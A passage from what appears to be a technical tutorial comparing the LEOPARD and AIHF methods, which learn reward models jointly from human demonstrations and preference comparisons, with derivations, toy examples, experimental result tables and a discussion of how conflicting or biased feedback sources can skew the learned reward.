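Suppose the tea robot has one good demonstration with a score of 2, two attempts of its own that each score 0, and a recording of a spill that scores −1. The probability of choosing the good demonstration from all four is 0.76, and the probability of choosing each of the robot's attempts over the spill is 0.73. The product of these three probabilities is 0.40, and training adjusts the reward model to raise it.

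The loss is the negative logarithm of this product. Unlike the inverse reinforcement learning loss in the two-stage baseline, it can't fall below zero, so training can stop when the loss levels off. A small loss also guarantees that the reward model ranks the trajectories correctly. If the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and feedback $j$ ranks $\tau_b$ above $\tau_a$, then

$$R_\theta(\tau_b)-R_\theta(\tau_a) > -\frac{1}{\beta_j}\log(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

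At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta_j = 1$, the better trajectory in each pair scores at least 2.25 points more than the worse one. Every pair is in the right order whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

This guarantee is hard to obtain with human data, because $\varepsilon$ bounds the total loss over all the feedback. With 1,000 comparisons, the average loss would have to be below 0.0007. If two raters disagree about a single pair, the total loss can't fall below $2\log 2$, and the guarantee no longer ensures the right order for any pair.

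### Why every demonstration needs its own term

A simpler formula would give the probability that a person chooses any one of the demonstrations from the whole collection:

$$\frac{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pos}}} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pos}}} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{agent}}} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}$$

Brown and colleagues show that one high-scoring demonstration can make the loss in this formula small even when another scores worse than the agent. For example, if two demonstrations score 5 and −3 and the agent's one attempt scores 0, the loss is 0.007. LEOPARD's formula has a separate term for the second demonstration, which raises the loss to 3.06.

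Training with the simpler formula also reinforces mistakes in the scores. The gradient raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to its current share of the numerator, so here almost all of the increase goes to the one that already scores 5. The scores depend on random weights at the start of training, so a demonstration that scores highest by chance can stay ahead permanently.

This matters when the agent has to learn in steps. Suppose it can learn the best behaviour only by first learning a demonstrated behaviour of middling quality. If the reward model scores that behaviour below what the agent does now, the agent won't learn either.

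### How LEOPARD trains

LEOPARD starts with random behaviour. In each round, it collects comparisons of the agent's clips, trains the reward model on all the feedback so far, and trains the agent on the new reward. The experiments used eight rounds.

Every trajectory the agent produces stays in a permanent pool, so the demonstrations always rank above some early, clumsy attempts. In the cup example, some of those attempts would show tilted cups, so the demonstrations would still provide evidence for keeping cups upright in later rounds. The automatic labels in the Atari experiment made a similar comparison, but only with the agent's first batch of clips.

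LEOPARD also adds a smoothness penalty, the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. It discourages sudden jumps in reward, which make learning harder for the agent. Reward training stops once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row.

### LEOPARD's results

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on the four control tasks introduced earlier, with 16 random seeds for each condition. A program supplied all the feedback. It generated comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry probabilities that LEOPARD assumes and took demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. The table gives average final scores and standard errors when each method's feedback budget was split evenly between comparisons and good demonstrations. For the two baselines, it shows the best result from several training lengths.

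| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 25 ± 226 | 1,540 ± 374 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | −172 ± 74 | 1 ± 163 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 ± 50 | −684 ± 32 | −1,720 ± 548 |
| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | 150 ± 131 | −766 ± 216 |

LEOPARD's lead is large on every task, but it doesn't show how much training in two stages hurts performance, because the methods differed in other ways. LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which neither baseline could use, and it had a different loss, a smoothness penalty and a flexible stopping rule. The amount of feedback could also have favoured LEOPARD, because the team chose it at a level where LEOPARD did moderately well.

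AILP's scores are further evidence that joint training is not the whole explanation. AILP also learns from both sources at once, but it scored below the two-stage baseline on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking. The test used only AILP's loss functions, leaving out its initial exploration phase and its method for choosing informative comparisons, on the grounds that LEOPARD could use those too.

Much of LEOPARD's advantage appears even without comparisons. With demonstrations alone, it scored 5,020 on Half Cheetah, against 1,790 for inverse reinforcement learning. It also scored higher on Lunar Lander and Ant, but not on Cliff Walking. To isolate the effect of learning from both kinds of feedback at once, LEOPARD's reward model would also have to be trained on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, with the same data and loss. The team did not report such a test.

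They did vary the mixture of feedback. The total budget stayed the same, so each added kind of feedback replaced some of the others:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
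| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture of feedback was best in every environment. Combining preference comparisons with good demonstrations did consistently well, but good demonstrations alone scored higher on Lunar Lander and Ant. The combination scored highest on Half Cheetah, but its lead of 630 points over demonstrations alone is within the error. These results therefore support combining sources less strongly than they support using LEOPARD over the baselines.

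The paper's text describes the full mixture as the best for Cliff Walking, but good and bad demonstrations together scored higher in its results. Bad demonstrations probably help there because the main danger, walking off the cliff, is simple and carries a 100-point penalty. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a robot can move badly in many ways, so a recording of one failure may be much less useful than the good demonstration it replaced.

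### AIHF: a reward that has to explain the demonstrations

AIHF keeps the original idea that a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. Like other practical forms of inverse reinforcement learning, it samples the alternatives from a policy trained on the current reward. For a language model, the problem has two levels:

$$\max_\theta\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

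$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

The upper level chooses the reward's weights $\theta$. The first term of its objective measures how probable the demonstrations are under the policy $\pi_\theta$, and the second measures how well the reward predicts the comparisons. The lower level requires $\pi_\theta$ to be the best policy for that reward, with a penalty for deviating from a starting policy $\pi_0$. The coefficient $w_1$ sets how much the demonstrations count.

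If $w_1 = 0$, the upper level no longer depends on the policy. The developer can then fit the reward to the comparisons first and train the policy afterwards, which is the standard way to learn from preferences. In this case, the demonstrations affect the result only through $\pi_0$.

With a positive $w_1$, the algorithm alternates between the levels. It improves the policy for the current reward, then draws a demonstration $y_E$, an answer $y_A$ from the new policy and a comparison. The reward's weights move in the direction

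$$w_1\big[\nabla r_\theta(y_E)-\nabla r_\theta(y_A)\big]+\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l))\big)\big[\nabla r_\theta(y_w)-\nabla r_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The first part raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's answer. The second part raises the reward of the preferred answer and lowers the reward of the rejected one, making smaller changes when the model already ranks them correctly.

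Li and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so running 100 times as many rounds reduces it about tenfold. Under these assumptions, training approaches a point where the objective is flat, which may not be the best reward.

Dropping the requirement that the policy be optimal for a separate reward gives two variants of AIHF that need less computation. Direct AIHF adds the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss, which is one of the remedies for forgetting described earlier. Self-Play AIHF adds a SPIN loss instead.

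### Pooling evidence or adding rewards

Li and colleagues explain the advantage of joint learning with a problem that has only a few possible answers and a separate reward for each. In this setting, the standard pipeline acts on the sum of two rewards. One is implicit in the cloned policy, and the other comes from the comparisons. AIHF fits one reward to all the data. With two answers and $\beta = w_1 = 1$ per item of data, AIHF gives the first answer a probability of

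$$\frac{\#\{\text{demonstrations of it}\}+\#\{\text{comparisons it wins}\}}{\#\{\text{demonstrations}\}+\#\{\text{comparisons}\}}$$

In their example, the two answers are equally good. Each answer appears in 50 of the 100 demonstrations, but by chance the first answer wins 6 of the 10 comparisons. The table's second row swaps the dataset sizes, and the third applies the same formulas to sources that agree.

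| Demonstrations of first answer | Comparisons it wins | True rate | Pipeline | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, the pipeline gives the small, noisy dataset as much influence as the large one. In the third, it counts the same reward twice because it adds two complete estimates of it, one from each source.

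Whether 0.94 is a mistake depends on the developer's aim. AIHF reproduces how often people choose the better answer, but many developers want a model to choose it more often than people do. They can train a final policy on AIHF's reward with a weaker penalty, which sharpens the policy without giving a small dataset extra influence.

The team also simulated 50 possible answers of almost equal quality. The 2,000 demonstrations covered only the first 45, while the comparisons covered every pair 200 times. The pipeline gave the other five answers no probability because they had none in the policy it cloned from the demonstrations. AIHF could learn their value from the comparisons. The test favours AIHF, since it had about 245,000 comparisons and raters in the usual pipeline would never have seen those five answers.

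### AIHF's results with language models

Li and colleagues first trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used 10,000 preferred answers as demonstrations, and a separate reward model scored the results. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the average scores were:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
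| DPO | 0.463 ± 0.093 | 0.474 ± 0.052 |
| SPIN | 0.625 ± 0.048 | 0.625 ± 0.048 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 0.896 ± 0.095 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.640 ± 0.102 | 0.674 ± 0.096 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 ± 0.036 | 0.798 ± 0.026 |
| AIHF | 1.167 ± 0.157 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

Halving the comparisons lowered the RLHF score by 0.186 and the AIHF score by only 0.023. This fits the idea that demonstrations can make up for scarce comparisons. But the demonstrations were winning answers from a preference dataset, so the two sources were almost guaranteed to agree.

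The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 208,000 dialogues from UltraChat as demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback, both public datasets. The model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and averaged 59.46% on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Further training raised the average to 63.19% with DPO, 64.29% with Direct AIHF, 64.50% with Self-Play AIHF and 64.75% with AIHF.

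More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On that test, AIHF scored 58.38% and DPO 53.17%. The team could not run AIHF with PPO at this size on their hardware, so they trained the policy with an online form of DPO. The reward model scored several new answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

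The comparison of the reward models on RewardBench is the most useful result for judging whether information went unused. The team started the reward model from the fine-tuned Mistral model, so the features it inherited might already contain what the demonstrations could add.

| Category | Comparisons only | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11% | 94.41% |
| Difficult chat | 56.58% | 55.37% |
| Safety | 63.69% | 63.98% |
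| Reasoning | 69.22% | 76.75% |
| Average | 71.15% | 72.63% |

Adding demonstrations to reward training improved reasoning by 7.5 points and slightly lowered both chat scores. The inherited features and the comparisons were therefore enough for every category except reasoning. The team reported no repeated runs for this test, so differences of about a point may be noise.

### AIHF's results in simulated control

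In three simulated walking and hopping tasks, the demonstrations came from an expert and the compared behaviour came from weaker policies. On average, the preferred behaviour scored 85% of the expert's score in Hopper, 81% in HalfCheetah and 93% in Walker2d. Each method had 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons, and the results are averages over three runs.

AIHF outperformed both the standard pipeline and a DPO-like method for multi-step tasks, even though it started from a random policy and they started from a cloned one. The pipeline started well but didn't improve, plausibly because it learned its reward only from comparisons of mediocre behaviour. AIHF also fitted its reward to the expert's behaviour.

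Joint learning should help most here, because the demonstrations are better than anything in the comparisons. The experiment does not test cases where raters know better than the demonstrator.

Several of the AIHF researchers return to the method in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They note that both stages of the usual pipeline maximise the likelihood of human choices, so the maths does not require separating them. They also show that supervised fine-tuning and SPIN are special cases of learning a reward from demonstrations.

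For practical training from demonstrations, the tutorial recommends a bounded loss, such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model, instead of the difference in reward between a demonstration and the model's answer. This loss always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer, which Zeng and colleagues consider reasonable if the expert data are of high quality.

### When the agent surpasses the demonstrator

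That assumption fails once the agent outperforms the person it learned from. LEOPARD would still rank the demonstration above the agent's attempt, and this false ranking can change the learned reward.

Suppose the reward is a weight $w$ times speed. A person demonstrates carrying the tea at speed 1 but would be happier with 1.5. The robot's pool contains $k$ attempts at speed 1.5 for each attempt in which it never moved. With one demonstration and no comparisons, the weight that fits LEOPARD's formula best is

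$$w=\frac{\ln(2/k)}{1.5}$$

When $k = 1$, the weight is 0.46, and the robot learns that speed is good. The weight falls to zero when $k = 2$ and to −0.46 when $k = 4$, at which point the robot learns to prefer standing still. As the robot improves, its good attempts start to count as evidence against the behavior that made them good.

AIHF has a milder version of the problem. It contrasts the demonstration with the current policy's behaviour, so its demonstration term lowers $w$ while the policy is faster than the demonstrator on average, and stops when their average speeds match. The robot is then only as fast as the demonstrator, much as the margin loss limited the Atari agents in Enduro.

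Comparisons can correct the weight in both methods, but LEOPARD makes this harder than necessary because it selects clips only from the agent's own behaviour, so raters can never choose the robot's fast attempt over the demonstration. A developer could include demonstrations among the options and drop the automatic ranking wherever a rater disagrees with it, or could rank demonstrations above only the agent's early attempts.

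Brown and colleagues already made one such exception. In Cliff Walking, they removed the rule that ranked the agent's attempts above the bad demonstrations, because the agent could behave just as badly. A developer could likewise remove the rule that ranks good demonstrations above the agent's attempts, but would need to notice when the agent had outperformed them. Brown and colleagues' demonstrators had trained on the true reward, so the experiments were not designed to test this problem.

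### How much each source should count

The weight given to each source can determine whether the learned reward favors or penalizes speed. Suppose the case with $k = 4$ also includes ten comparisons in which raters prefer a fast attempt to a stationary one. If every term counts equally, the fitted weight on speed is about 2.3 with one demonstration and about −0.2 with a hundred identical ones. The extra ninety-nine contain no new information about speed, but together they outweigh the ten comparisons.

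LEOPARD weights each kind of feedback by its amount of data, measured in steps. On Half Cheetah, a demonstration lasts 1,000 steps and a clip 32, so one demonstration counts as much as about 31 comparisons. On Lunar Lander, where demonstrations last 250 steps, one counts as much as about 8. The developer doesn't have to choose a weight, but a recording's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about what someone wants.

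The developer has to choose $w_1$ in AIHF, as with the weight in ALRIGHT. Li and colleagues tested three values for Direct AIHF on the leaderboard. The average score was 63.46% at 0.01, 63.80% at 0.001 and 64.28% at 0.0001. All three beat DPO, so the method works with a wide range of weights. But the score rose as the demonstrations counted for less, even though removing them entirely should reduce the method to DPO, which scored lower. The best weight may be smaller still, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

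Weighting demonstrations and comparisons by their quantity is unsafe when the two conflict. Suppose a driver merges fast in 90 of 100 recordings but chooses a gentle merge in 9 of 10 comparisons. The pooling formula implies that AIHF would merge fast 83% of the time, and the standard pipeline 50%. If the comparisons reflect what the driver wants, AIHF would favour the wrong merge, and it would favour the gentle one only if each comparison counted for more than ten recordings.

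Pooling is the better rule when both sources are noisy measurements of the same reward, because the errors average out. It is worse here because fast merging is a consistent habit, and more recordings only make the learner more confident in it. The learner can't determine from the data alone which case applies. Lowering the rationality coefficient for the recordings wouldn't solve the problem either, because the coefficient models random mistakes and this mistake always goes in the same direction.

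Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof developed a method for this kind of disagreement, but it has not scaled to neural networks. In the meantime, a developer can fit a reward to each source separately, look for behaviours on which the two rewards disagree strongly, and ask the person about those behaviours directly.

### The cost of joint training

The standard language-model pipeline fits its reward model once, but AIHF has to update the policy before each change to the reward, because its demonstration term compares the demonstrations with new answers from a policy trained on the current reward. Stopping the policy's training early saves time but makes this comparison less accurate.

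The variants that need less computation had mixed results. Direct AIHF, which doesn't use a separate reward model, scored less than half a point below full AIHF on the leaderboard for the Mistral model. For the smaller Pythia model with 5,000 comparisons, it scored 0.752, far below full AIHF's 1.167.

This objection is weaker in robotics, where learning from comparisons already alternates between training the reward model and training the agent, because raters have to judge the agent's latest behaviour. LEOPARD follows the same cycle. Its main additional work is scoring demonstrations and stored trajectories, which it samples in batches.

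### One model for two kinds of choice

Both methods assume that demonstrations and comparisons follow the same exponential rule. This assumption is explicit in the derivation of AIHF, where a comparison is a demonstration with all but two options removed, and removing options doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain. Economists call this last property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

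Demonstrations and comparisons can seem to imply different rewards even when people's preferences are consistent. Suppose a demonstrator walks along the wall half the time and round the rug the other half, but the rug route has two versions that nobody can tell apart. The wall route then appears in 50% of the recordings and each rug version in 25%. With no prior preference among routes, the Boltzmann rule implies that the wall route's reward is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than that of either rug version. But a rater who compares the wall route with either version finds them equally good. A joint learner has to compromise between these two results, even though the demonstrator and the rater both value the routes equally.

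This problem is worse for text, because people can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways. AIHF reduces it by measuring demonstrations against its starting policy, which already gives common phrasings a higher probability than rare ones.

But with this remedy, the demonstration term can act as a second penalty for leaving the demonstrators' habits. If the starting policy already imitates the demonstrators perfectly, a reward of zero everywhere explains the demonstrations, and the demonstration term penalises any reward that would change the policy. For the question about alcohol and tablets, raters want the model to ask which tablets the user takes, while the demonstration term pulls it back towards reassurance. Li and colleagues found that AIHF moved less far from its starting model than standard RLHF did, which they count as an advantage.

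The model can also fail when the feedback consists only of comparisons. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No single reward can reproduce this cycle. LEOPARD stores each comparison as a separate ordering, so its formula still works with contradictory comparisons, but its best fit here gives all three answers the same score.

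An alternative is to learn the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without scoring either, and then search for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Zeng and colleagues cite a summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way beat one trained with RLHF in 59.8% of head-to-head comparisons. The search is harder because two policies have to improve against each other. The method also learns only from comparisons, so a developer who wanted to include demonstrations would still have to decide which answers each demonstration should be preferred to, and with what probability.
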